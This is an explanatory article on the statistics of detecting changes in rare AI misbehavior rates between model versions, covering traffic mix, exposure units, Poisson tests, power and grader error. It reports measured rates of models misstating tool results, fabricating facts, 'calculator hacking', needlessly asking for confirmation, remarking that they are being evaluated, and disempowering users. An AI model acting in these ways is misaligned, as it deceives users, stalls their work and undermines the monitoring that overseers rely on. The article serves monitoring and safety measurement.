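# Detecting Changes in Rare Behavior Rates Between AI Model Versions When the Traffic Mix Shifts

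## What a change in a behavior rate means

Companies that run AI assistants replace the underlying model every few months, and every version misbehaves in some small share of its responses, for instance by inventing the result of a web search or encouraging a user's delusion. To find out how often this happens, developers sample recorded conversations and pass them to a grader, a model or classifier that labels whether a response shows a defined behavior. They then compute the behavior rate by dividing the number of times the behavior occurs by the number of opportunities they counted. Those opportunities, which may be conversation turns, tasks, tool calls or users, are the version's exposure. The rate ratio is the new version's rate divided by the old version's, so a ratio of 2 means the behavior has become twice as common.

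In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 unwanted behaviors in the ChatGPT traffic of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All 20 were more common than once in a million assistant turns. The rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 turns (the model remarks in its reasoning that it is in an evaluation) to 322.3 per 100,000 (it presents as true something its own reasoning indicates is not).

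Suppose now that the flags per million turns rise in the weeks after a release. Did the model get worse?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, showed "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave a user with false beliefs or with value judgments and decisions that are not really the user's own. The paper applied one set of classifiers to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe flags rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The paper does not attribute the rise to the new models or any other single cause, and Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work that it could not pinpoint the reason.

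### Four things that move a rate

An observed rate can change because of the model, the traffic mix, the measurement or chance. A release can affect several of these in the same week.

The term "the model" is ambiguous because users interact with a deployed system: trained weights plus a system prompt, safety filters and the machinery that serves requests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that their own figures describe OpenAI's models with the full safety stack around them. The parts around the weights can change while the model's name stays the same. According to an Anthropic postmortem, a bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, two more bugs followed, and then a change in load balancing increased the affected traffic. Some users got a degraded model while others got a normal one, so their reports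 conflicted. To determine whether the new weights caused a change in a behavior rate, a developer has to know what else changed around release day.

The traffic mix is the share of the total that comes from each kind of task, user, product and setting. A stratum is one slice of that traffic, defined only by facts that hold before the model responds. Answer length can't define a stratum, for example, because a new version that writes longer answers would move traffic into the "long answers" stratum. Behavior rates differ widely between strata. In a sample of Claude conversations from December 2025, Anthropic found disempowerment potential in about 9.5% of those on relationships and lifestyle and in almost none on software development. If a product had only these two kinds of traffic, with a rate of zero for software, growth in relationship conversations from 5% to 10% of the total would double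 the overall rate from about 0.48% to 0.95% without any change in the model.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether a shift between domains explained the increase. The six domains with the highest rates did take a growing share of the feedback data, but the rates inside those domains rose too, so the shift cannot explain the whole increase. The users within a domain may also have changed. Signs of user vulnerability became more common over the period, which could mean that more vulnerable people were giving feedback, or that the same people had become more willing to disclose their troubles. The timing also fits a pure model effect poorly, because the increase built up over several months, while a worse model alone should have produced a sudden rise at release.

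The traffic mix can change quickly without any change of version. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the user base of Claude Code, its coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suggests that hobby projects gave way to narrower work tasks after the holidays. In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that for the median category, the rate varied more within one version than between consecutive versions. For the categories that moved most, the change between versions was larger. They warn that system prompt updates during a deployment complicate this comparison, so not all of the variation within a version comes from changes in traffic.

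Measurement includes every step between the model's response and the reported rate. Strictly, a production rate is the rate at which a particular grader flags responses. After OpenAI changed its graders, the original GPT-5 rates were no longer comparable with those of later models, so Williams and colleagues had to use recomputed ones. Changes in measurement matter more as the behavior gets rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that small differences in method can significantly affect the figures for very uncommon events. It compares this to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A slightly more lenient grader can therefore lower the measured rate by more than training did.

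A measured rate also depends on how conversations enter the sample. The Claude trend comes from interactions that users chose to rate. As models improve, fewer people complain about basic failures, so disempowering exchanges can make up a larger share of the remaining feedback even if they are no more common in Claude's traffic overall. This effect could be classed as a change in either mix or measurement, but in both cases the rise would not mean that the new model behaves worse.

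The remaining explanation for a changed rate is chance, because very small counts vary a lot from one measurement to the next. Sheahan and Carroll note that one event in 100,000 samples is already a rate of 0.001%, and that the true rate must be about three times as high for a 95% chance of seeing any events at all.

Two versions with the same true rate can produce different counts by chance. Suppose that both have a true rate of one event per million turns, that the developer examines a million turns from each, that the grader makes no errors and that events occur independently. The expected count for each version is one, but the actual count is often zero, two or three. The new version will show more events than the old one in about 35% of such comparisons. If the developer raises an alarm whenever the new count is higher, all of these will be false alarms, meaning signals of a change when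 the true rates are equal.

If the new version's true rate doubles, the same rule detects the change about 61% of the time. This is the rule's power, the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size when the change is real. The developer can cut false alarms to about 4% by requiring a lead of at least three events, but power then falls to about 18%. A test with such low power that detects no change is very weak evidence that the rate stayed the same. Power also depends on the size of the change, so it is much higher for a tenfold rise than for a doubling. More traffic can reduce false alarms and increase power at the same time, but behaviors this rare require a great deal of it.

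Assuming that events are independent makes the test look more precise than it is. If one persistent user triggers the behavior eight times in an afternoon, those events provide closer to one independent observation than eight.

### Realized change and change at a fixed mix

Even if the developer knew every rate exactly, with no error from chance or measurement, the question "Did the behavior become more common?" would have two different answers.

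A version's overall behavior rate is the sum of w × r over all strata, where w is a stratum's share of traffic and r is the version's behavior rate in that stratum. The realized change compares the old version's rates, weighted by the old traffic, with the new version's rates, weighted by the new traffic, so both w and r may differ. This change concerns how many events will occur per unit of exposure once the new version is live. The change at a fixed mix uses the same w for both versions, so only r can differ. It measures how the two versions differ on the same traffic.

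Williams and colleagues write r(X) for model X's rate in its own deployment, and r(X → Y) for its rate when it answers conversations recorded under an earlier model Y. In production, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2 to 206.8 under GPT-5.4, a ratio of about 3.2. When GPT-5.4 answered conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, the estimated rate was 198.2, a ratio of about 3.0 on the old mix (both ratios are calculated from the paper's rates). These figures suggest that the new model accounts for nearly all of the increase. This inference is loose, because the replay did not reproduce production conditions perfectly, and for another category, calculator hacking, the replay estimate was 21 times too low.

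The realized change is the right quantity for anything that depends on volume, including harm to users, which is no smaller when a shift in the traffic mix caused the increase. A team that reviews flagged conversations needs it to estimate how many will arrive next month. Others need it to decide whether the total number of affected users calls for a new safeguard, or whether the company is still within a limit it has promised to keep.

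Decisions about whether to ship, roll back or retrain a model should be based on the change in the behavior rate at a fixed traffic mix. If the realized rate doubles only because a new feature has attracted people in crisis, and those people stay, restoring the old version would not lower the rate, because it would behave just as badly with them. The realized rate can also stay flat when the new model is worse, if traffic becomes safer at the same time.

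Even when the traffic mix is fixed, the ratio depends on which mix is chosen. For example, if the new version is worse at medical questions and better at everything else, the ratio varies with the share of medical questions. The old version's recent traffic is the natural choice before release, because it is what the developer has. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that past conversations may not match what people bring to a more capable model, or what they do after a major product change, a world event or a change of season. Any report of a fixed-mix ratio should therefore name the mix.

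### What to count

The choice of exposure can create or hide a change in the rate, and the effect is large for agents because they take many actions to finish one task.

Suppose both versions commit one bad action per million tool calls, but the old version makes 20 calls per task and the new one makes 40. Over a million tasks, the old version commits 20 bad actions and the new version 40. The rate ratio is 1 per tool call and 2 per task, and both ratios are correct. (If the developer counts tasks with at least one bad action, the ratio is slightly under 2, because a few tasks will contain more than one.) A user who delegates the same work as before now runs twice the risk, but a dashboard that tracks only the rate per tool call would show no change.

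The denominator of a behavior rate depends partly on the model, which determines the number of tool calls and, to a degree, the number of turns. OpenAI's list includes a behavior called confirmation hacking, in which the model asks for needless confirmation when it should finish the task. A version that does this more often adds turns that mostly contain none of the other listed behaviors, which lowers its per-turn rate for each of them.

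| Unit | Question it suits | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | How often does a single response go wrong? | A version that asks more questions adds harmless turns and dilutes the rate |
| Tool call | How often does a single action go wrong? | A version that makes more calls per task can do more harm at the same rate |
| Conversation | How many conversations contain the behavior? | Long conversations offer more chances than short ones |
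| Task | How much bad behavior comes with a given amount of work? | Someone must decide where a task begins and ends, and the logs may not link its steps |
| User | How many people meet the behavior? | The figure depends on the time window and on how heavily each person uses the product |

Even in ordinary chat, a rate per user can be much higher than a rate per message. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it estimated 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are signals about users, not model misbehavior, but rates of misbehavior can differ between users and messages in the same way. A rate per user also grows with the measurement window, since a person has more chances to encounter a rare event in a month than in a week, so comparing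 two versions requires windows of equal length.

Sometimes the choice of unit depends on what the logs record. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests to its public API into sessions, so its study of agents there analyzed nearly a million individual tool calls. It acknowledges that such a sample over-represents deployments that make many calls, such as coding workflows that edit files repeatedly. In Claude Code, its own product, the company can follow whole sessions.

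A behavior's rate also depends on which units count as opportunities. A model can misstate a tool's output only if it has used a tool or pretends to have used one. Williams and colleagues divide by all assistant turns, which is sensible for forecasting how often users will encounter the behavior. But if a new version uses tools twice as often and is just as honest about each use, its rate per 100,000 turns will roughly double. Dividing by the turns in which the model used a tool would separate greater use from greater dishonesty, but the model's behavior would again affect the denominator.

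Tasks and users are usually safer units than turns and tool calls for comparing versions, because the model has less influence over how many tasks or users there are. Rates per turn and per tool call are more useful afterwards, when the developer knows that harm per task has doubled and wants to find out whether each action became riskier or the model just takes more actions.

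## How much traffic it takes to detect a doubling

A million turns per version is too few to detect a doubling from one event per million turns to two. To calculate how many turns are enough, we assume for now that the grader makes no errors, both versions receive the same traffic mix, and the developer analyzes the data once, after collecting all of it.

### Comparing two counts

When events are rare and independent, the number a version produces follows a Poisson distribution. Its only parameter is the expected count, which is the behavior rate times the exposure. Let λ be the old version's rate, R the rate ratio, and N₀ and N₁ the exposures of the old and new versions. The expected counts are λN₀ and RλN₁.

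The developer wants to learn R but doesn't know λ. The usual way around this is to take the total number of events, K, as given and ask how many of them came from the new version. Each event came from the new version with probability

p = RN₁ / (RN₁ + N₀)

and λ has dropped out. With equal exposure, p is 1/2 if nothing changed and 2/3 if the rate doubled. The comparison is now the same problem as checking whether a coin is fair, and the number of tosses is the number of events. The millions of harmless turns matter only because it takes that many to produce the events.

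Przyborowski and Wilenski proposed the resulting test in 1940. Write p₀ for the value of p under no change, N₁/(N₀ + N₁). If x of the K events came from the new version, the p-value (the probability of a count at least this high if nothing changed) is

P = Σ C(K, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from x to K.

Suppose the old and new versions have equal exposure and produce 15 events in total, 12 of them from the new version. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 15 tosses 1.8% of the time, so this result passes a test at the 5% level. Eleven out of 15 does not pass, because the probability of 11 or more heads is 5.9%.

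The test is exact because it uses no large-sample approximation, but it is conservative. Counts are whole numbers, so the false-alarm rate in this example can be 1.8% or 5.9% but nothing in between. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) compares it with the E-test, which does not condition on the total. The E-test standardizes the difference between the two observed rates, then calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least that large if both versions shared one pooled rate. It detected real changes somewhat more often, and its false-alarm rate exceeded the nominal level only occasionally and by a small amount. The difference between the two tests shrinks as the counts grow.

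### The one-in-a-million case

The number of events that a test needs is approximately

K = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₁ is the value of p under the change that the developer wants to detect. The constant z_α sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, meaning one that looks only for a rise. The constant z_β sets the power and is 0.842 for 80%. The formula makes the gap between p₀ and p₁ wide enough that chance rarely carries an unchanged version over the alarm line, while a doubled version usually crosses it.

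For a doubling at equal exposure, the bracket is (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.471) / 0.1667, or about 7.3, and its square is 53.5, so the developer needs about 54 events in all. Each million turns per version yields three events on average, one from the old version and two from the new. Collecting 54 events therefore takes about 18 million turns per version, or 36 million in total.

This figure is slightly optimistic. With exactly 54 events, the exact test raises an alarm when 34 or more come from the new version, which happens only about 77% of the time if the rate has truly doubled. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson computed exact requirements for a doubling that correspond to 20 expected events from the old version and 40 from the new, or 20 million turns per version here. The exact test needs 28 million turns per version for 90% power.

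The requirement changes a good deal with the design of the comparison.

| Design, for a behavior that doubles from one to two per million turns | Calculated turns needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Equal exposure, one-sided 5% test | 18 million per version |
| Equal exposure, two-sided 5% test | 23 million per version |
| Equal exposure, 20 behaviors, one-sided with Bonferroni correction | 39 million per version |
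| Old rate known exactly, one-sided 5% test | 9 to 10 million for the new version |
| New version on 1% of traffic, one-sided 5% test | 8 to 10 million for the new version, 800 million to a billion in all |

A two-sided test, which looks for a fall as well as a rise, replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises the requirement to about 68 events. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives a common rule of thumb that provides a quick check, n = 16σ²/δ² per version, where σ² is the variance of the measured quantity and δ is the difference to detect. For a rare behavior, the variance of a single turn is about equal to the rate. Using the average of the two rates, 1.5 per million, and a difference of one per million, the rule gives 24 million turns per version. Using the old rate alone gives 16 million, which is too low because the doubled version's count varies more.

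If years of logs had established the old rate as exactly one per million, only the new version's count would be subject to chance. With 9.1 million turns, the developer would expect 9.1 events under no change and could raise an alarm at 15 or more. An unchanged version would trigger the alarm about 4.5% of the time and a doubled version about 80% of the time. This reduction in traffic depends on the old rate still applying to the current traffic and grader. Using a longer history makes the estimated rate more precise but also more likely to be out of date.

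A canary, the small share of traffic that receives a new version first, produces nearly the same situation. When a canary with a 1% share has handled 9 million turns, the old version has handled 891 million, so its rate is known almost exactly. The new version needs about half as many turns as in an equal split, but the product has to serve more than 20 times as much traffic to supply them. The developer does not need to grade all of that traffic. By the same formula, grading five old turns for every canary turn would require about 10 million canary turns and 50 million old ones. Grading the rest of the old traffic would reduce the requirement by only about 2 million canary turns.

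Ruling out a doubling takes more traffic than detecting one. If the two versions have the same rate, a developer needs about 26 million turns per version, rather than 18 million, for an 80% chance of being able to say with 95% confidence that the rate has not doubled. The 26 million figure comes from swapping 1/2 and 2/3 in the formula. A team that needs positive evidence of no doubling before widening a release should plan for the larger figure.

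### Base rates and smaller changes

The number of events needed depends on the rate ratio and the chosen error rates, and hardly at all on how rare the behavior is, so the traffic needed is inversely proportional to the base rate. Detecting a doubling from one per 100,000 turns takes about 1.8 million turns per version, and detecting a doubling from one per 10,000 takes 180,000. For "fabricated facts", which Williams and colleagues measured at 267.7 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2, it would take fewer than 7,000 turns per version.

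The size of the change matters much more. The exact figures in this table are the sample sizes Krishnamoorthy and Thomson published for the conditional test, converted into turns at a base rate of one per million. They are somewhat coarse because the paper rounds sample sizes up to whole units.

| Rate ratio | Million turns per version, formula | Million turns per version, exact test |
|---|---|---|
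| 1.25 | 222 | 232 |
| 1.5 | 61 | 66 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 7 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2 |

Detecting a 25% rise takes more than ten times as much traffic as detecting a doubling. For small changes, the traffic needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the change, so detecting a 10% rise takes about 1.3 billion turns per version. The approximation becomes less accurate toward the bottom of the table, where the old version's expected count falls to one or two.

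Detecting an improvement takes more traffic than detecting a deterioration by the same factor. A halving needs the same 54 events as a doubling, but when a one-in-a-million behavior halves, a million turns per version yield only 1.5 events across the two versions. The developer therefore needs about 36 million turns per version, twice as many as for a doubling.

### Testing many behaviors at once

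Developers track many behaviors per release. If a developer tests 20 unchanged behaviors, each at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so the developer would test each behavior at the 0.25% level. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the behaviors are correlated.

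Correcting for 20 tests raises z_α from 1.645 to 2.807 and the requirement from 18 to 39 million turns per version. The required traffic only about doubles because the tails of the normal distribution fall off quickly. All 20 tests can use the same turns, although the grading cost still grows with the number of behaviors. A developer who cares most about two or three severe behaviors can assign most of the 5% false-alarm allowance to them and use stricter thresholds for the others.

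### Zero counts

For very rare behaviors, the most common observation is no events. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing none in N turns is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is 3. A developer who sees no events in N turns can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. After a million turns with no events, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, triple a base rate of one per million.

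Seeing no events from the new version is weak evidence of improvement. If the old rate is exactly one event per million turns, the developer needs 3 million turns without an event before concluding that the new rate is lower.

The conditional test still works when one of the two counts is zero. Przyborowski and Wilenski illustrated it with a buyer of clover seed. A sample taken before shipping contained no seeds of dodder, a weed, and an equal sample taken on arrival contained three. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculated a two-sided p-value of 0.25 for this result with the conditional test and 0.088 with the E-test, so neither is significant at the 5% level. At equal exposure, a significant result at that level requires five events against none with a one-sided conditional test and six against none with a two-sided one.

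The rate ratio, however, has no finite value when the old count is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half an event to each count and calculating the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is called Jeffreys smoothing. When counts are tiny, the added half event largely determines the ratio. For example, if the old version has zero events and the new version has four in a sample of the same size, the estimated rate rises ninefold.

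### OpenAI's threshold for new behaviors

Finding a behavior that nobody listed in advance is a related problem, and Williams and colleagues preregistered a rule for it. They predicted that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate they derived from their sample size.

The paper assumes that its auditing procedure finds any new type that appears at least 10 times in the sample. It also assumes that there are at most 10 new types and allows a 5% probability of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the rate θ at which a type has exactly a 0.5% probability of appearing fewer than 10 times in a sample of N items.

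If the count follows a Poisson distribution, a behavior has to appear 20 times on average before the developer can be nearly sure of seeing it at least 10 times. Dividing 20 by the sample of about 700,000 items gives 2.86 per 100,000, the figure in the paper.

Allowing for 10 types raises the threshold only slightly, since a single type would still need 15.7 expected occurrences, or 2.2 per 100,000. Requiring 10 sightings raises it much more. If the audit could recognize a new behavior from one example, 5.3 expected occurrences would be enough, and the threshold would fall to about 0.76 per 100,000. The assumption that an audit never overlooks a type with 10 examples is largely untested. The paper's evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. The paper describes this evidence as limited because it covers a single,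 relatively common behavior.

The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type. Under the paper's assumptions, this rules out new types that occur more than 2.86 times per 100,000 items, but a behavior that occurs once per million would appear 0.7 times in the sample on average, so it could easily be absent. By the same rule, ruling out new types above one per million would take 20 million items. OpenAI put the lowest rate its replay experiments could measure at about one in 200,000 messages, and noted that a million-sample run is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Such a run has about a 10% chance of containing even one example.

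### Repeated events from the same user

All of these figures treat turns as independent, which turns from the same user or conversation usually are not.

Suppose that each user contributes m turns and that any two turns from one user have correlation ρ. The variance of the total count is then larger than it would be under independence by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. To keep the same power, the developer has to multiply the required traffic by this factor.

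For rare behaviors, ρ is approximately the probability that one turn shows the behavior given that another turn from the same user does. For a one-in-a-million behavior, a ρ of 0.01 means that a user who has triggered it once is 10,000 times as likely as average to trigger it on any other turn. If users contribute 50 turns each, the design effect at this ρ is 1.49, which raises the requirement from 18 million turns per version to about 27 million. At ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 3.45 and the requirement rises to 62 million. If a few heavy users supply much of the traffic, the design effect is larger than the formula gives with an average m.

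One remedy is to sample one turn per user, which sets m to 1, but this gives light and heavy users equal weight, so the result no longer estimates the rate over all turns. Another is to keep all the turns and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between users. The developer can also count affected users instead of events, although this treats a user with one bad response the same as a user with 50.

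### Why small samples exaggerate

If a developer can collect only 5 million turns instead of 18 million and the rate has doubled, about 15 events will occur, five from the old version and ten from the new. With 15 events, the exact test requires at least 12 from the new version, so the observed rise must be at least fourfold to pass. About 21% of comparisons with 15 events will pass, and all of them will overstate the true change by a factor of two or more.

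With 54 events, the threshold for an alarm is a split of 34 to 20, a ratio of 1.7. Estimates close to the true ratio of 2 can cross it, so the average estimate that triggers an alarm is not far from 2.

Kohavi and colleagues call this exaggeration the winner's curse and cite work by Gelman and Carlin on how it grows as power falls. Below 50% power, the exaggeration is so large that estimates of a change's size are meaningless, and below 10%, the estimated direction is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Their example is a published test of two web pages, in which 3 of 82 visitors took the desired action on one page and 12 of 75 on the other. The publisher announced a 337% improvement with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi and colleagues had been involved in tens of thousands of such tests and had never seen an improvement close to that size. They calculated that detecting a more plausible 10%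 change would have required about 41,600 visitors per page, and that this test had about 3% power to detect one.

Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be false, because the test detects fewer real changes while chance produces false alarms at the same rate. If one test in ten has a real improvement to find, false positives make up 22% of the significant improvements at 80% power and 53% at 20% power, according to the same paper. The paper also warns against calculating power afterwards from the observed change, since this only restates the p-value. The developer has to choose the size of change that matters before looking at the data.

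### Testing published changes

Williams and colleagues published production rates for nine categories of disallowed content across four versions of GPT-5. This table gives their rates in events per 100,000 assistant turns. The last column gives the ratio of GPT-5.4's rate to GPT-5.2's, with a calculated 95% interval.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Ratio, 5.2 to 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
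| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.6 (too few events for an interval) |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.5) |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 (0.98 to 3.0) |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 1.2 (0.76 to 1.9) |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 0.86 (0.56 to 1.3) |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.1) |
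| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.89) |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.1 (0.92 to 1.4) |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 1.2 (1.1 to 1.5) |

The paper does not report the counts behind these rates, so the intervals use estimated counts. Williams and colleagues list about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4, and their graders labeled only the final assistant turn. Assuming one graded turn per conversation, the hate rates of 17.8 and 39.0 per 100,000 correspond to about 36 events for GPT-5.2 and about 273 for GPT-5.4. The interval is calculated from the logarithm of the ratio of the rates, which has a standard error of √(1/x₀ + 1/x₁) for counts x₀ and x₁.

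For hate, the samples are unequal, so the conditional test expects 7/9 of the 309 events, or about 240, to come from GPT-5.4 if the rate had not changed. The reconstructed count is 273, an excess that would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 comparisons. The change easily passes a Bonferroni correction for 20 behaviors and would remain clear with a design effect of 2. It is a realized change, so a shift in the traffic mix may account for part of it. The result also depends on the baseline, because GPT-5.4's rate is more than twice GPT-5.2's but about the same as GPT-5.1's.

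The fall in self-harm from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 turns corresponds to about 10 events for the earlier version and 26 for GPT-5.4. If the rate had not changed, GPT-5.4 would be expected to account for 28 of the 36 events, and a count of 26 or lower would occur 27% of the time. The data are compatible with a fall of almost two thirds and with a rise of half. If the true fall was 26%, as in the published rates, samples of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and reliable detection would take about 3.2 million turns per version. These samples give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling only for behaviors that occur at least about six times per 100,000 turns, 60 times as often as once in a million.

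Detecting a change depends on the number of events as much as on the size of the ratio. The 1.7-fold rise in sexual content involving minors rests on about 14 events under GPT-5.2, and its interval just includes a ratio of 1, meaning no change. The rise in other sexual content is much smaller, but it rests on about 177 events and its interval excludes 1. The rise in other sexual content and the fall in violent wrongdoing would each be significant in a single two-sided test at the 5% level, but neither would remain significant after a correction for 20 behaviors.

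The largest ratio in the paper is a 17.9-fold rise in extremism between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. The paper lists about 200,000 conversations for each of these versions, and a single event in a sample that size would give a rate of 0.5. The rate of 0.1 must therefore have a larger denominator, and the counts cannot be recovered from the published figures. If GPT-5.2's denominator was also larger than 200,000, the calculated intervals are too wide. With a million turns, the self-harm interval would narrow to about 0.46 to 1.2, which still includes 1, or no change.

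The extremism ratio depends on very few events, whatever the denominators were. If each sample contained a million turns, the rates would correspond to one event under GPT-5 and about 20 under GPT-5.1. A rise would be clear, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 3 to about 800, and one more event under GPT-5 would halve the estimated ratio.

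## How grader errors change the comparison

Nobody can read 36 million turns, so at this scale a grader does the counting. It makes two kinds of error: it misses some events, and it flags some harmless turns. Its sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless turns that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. If λ is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

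flagged rate = sλ + f(1 − λ)

The first term is the rate of true positives, and the second is the rate of false positives. When a behavior is rare, 1 − λ is very close to 1, so false positives add nearly f to every version's measured rate.

When a behavior is rare, false positives distort its measured rate much more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share were 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would roughly double the measured share, while missing a tenth of the violations would lower it by only a tenth.

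### A doubling that looks like a 9% rise

Suppose a grader misses nothing and wrongly flags 10 harmless turns per million, a specificity of 99.999%. If the true rate doubles from one to two per million, flags rise only from 11 to 12 per million. By the formula used for perfect graders, detecting that rise takes about 3,270 flags across both versions, or 142 million turns per version, compared with 18 million for a perfect grader. With only 18 million turns per version, the test has about 22% power.

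Ten false positives per million is hard to achieve, but some graders may do it. A grader's false-positive rate can't be much higher than its total flag rate, and OpenAI's extremism grader flagged only 8 of every million GPT-5.2 turns, although that figure is based on very few flags. Other tasks are much harder. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) tested AI scanners that search agent transcripts for faults in the benchmark, such as leaked answers. Single scanners had specificities between 84% and 97%, and even 97% means 30,000 false positives per million.

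### Reviewing every flag

The grader in the example narrows 36 million turns, 18 million per version, to about 414 flags, of which 54 are real. At five minutes per flag, one person could review them all in a working week. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the comparison again has 54 real events and 80% power.

The table gives the calculated requirements for detecting an increase from one to two per million, assuming equal exposure, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

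| Grader and procedure | Counted events per million, old and new | Turns per version | Flags to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 and 2 | 18 million | none |
| 10 false positives per million, no review | 11 and 12 | 142 million | none |
| Same grader, perfect review | 1 and 2 | 18 million | 414 |
| Same grader, reviewers wrong 5% of the time | 1.45 and 2.4 | 26 million | about 600 |
| Same grader with 50% sensitivity, no review | 10.5 and 11 | 532 million | none |
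| Same grader with 50% sensitivity, perfect review | 0.5 and 1 | 36 million | about 770 |
| 1,000 false positives per million, no review | 1,001 and 1,002 | 12.4 billion | none |
| 1,000 false positives per million, perfect review | 1 and 2 | 18 million | about 36,000 |

Review still works at 1,000 false positives per million, but reviewers must read more than 600 flags for each real event. A second, more careful model can filter out some flags first, though it may also discard real events.

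The grader should err toward flagging, because review can remove false positives but can't recover events the grader missed. One way to do this is to run two graders and review anything either one flags. Mohl and colleagues combined two scanners this way to look for ambiguous answer formats. The scanners had sensitivities of 25% and 45% alone and 61% together, but specificity fell to 87%. Pinterest instead tunes its labeler to produce few false positives, because its labels go straight into the published metric and people check only a sample of them.

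### Events the grader misses

If sensitivity is 50% for both versions, reviewers confirm half as many events from each. The expected ratio is still 2, but collecting enough events takes 36 million turns per version. Missed events also make a zero count weaker evidence of a low rate. With no confirmed events in N turns and sensitivity s, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(sN), so at 50% sensitivity, a million turns with no confirmed events are still consistent with a true rate of six per million. Mohl and colleagues' planned sample sizes follow the same arithmetic. Ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if human graders with 80% sensitivity review them, or 120 if scanners with 50% sensitivity do.

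To estimate sensitivity, reviewers must check turns the grader did not flag, but a simple random sample of these is nearly useless. With 50% sensitivity, a missed event occurs about once in two million turns, so 10,000 random turns have a 0.5% chance of containing one. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that random sampling is unbiased but very noisy when defects are rare. The ideal design would sample only the defects, but that requires already having the labels.

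A developer can sample suspicious turns more heavily and weight each reviewed turn by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose 1,800 of 18 million turns score just below the grader's threshold. If reviewers read 600 of them at random, each missed event they find counts as three. If they also read 2,000 of the remaining turns at random, each of those represents about 9,000 turns, so a single missed event among them would add 500 per million to the estimated rate. This design measures missed events just below the threshold well but reveals very little about events that the grader scores as plainly harmless.

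Even a good design needs enough real events. Mohl and colleagues calculated that about 100 verified positives would be needed to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. They struggled to collect that many even after oversampling flagged transcripts. If the behavior occurs once per million turns, finding 100 events would require about 100 million turns.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

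If the error rates are known, a developer can solve the flagged-rate equation for the true rate:

estimated true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model graders, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and f as well as in the flagged rate. They estimate s and f from a calibration set of responses that both people and the grader have labeled.

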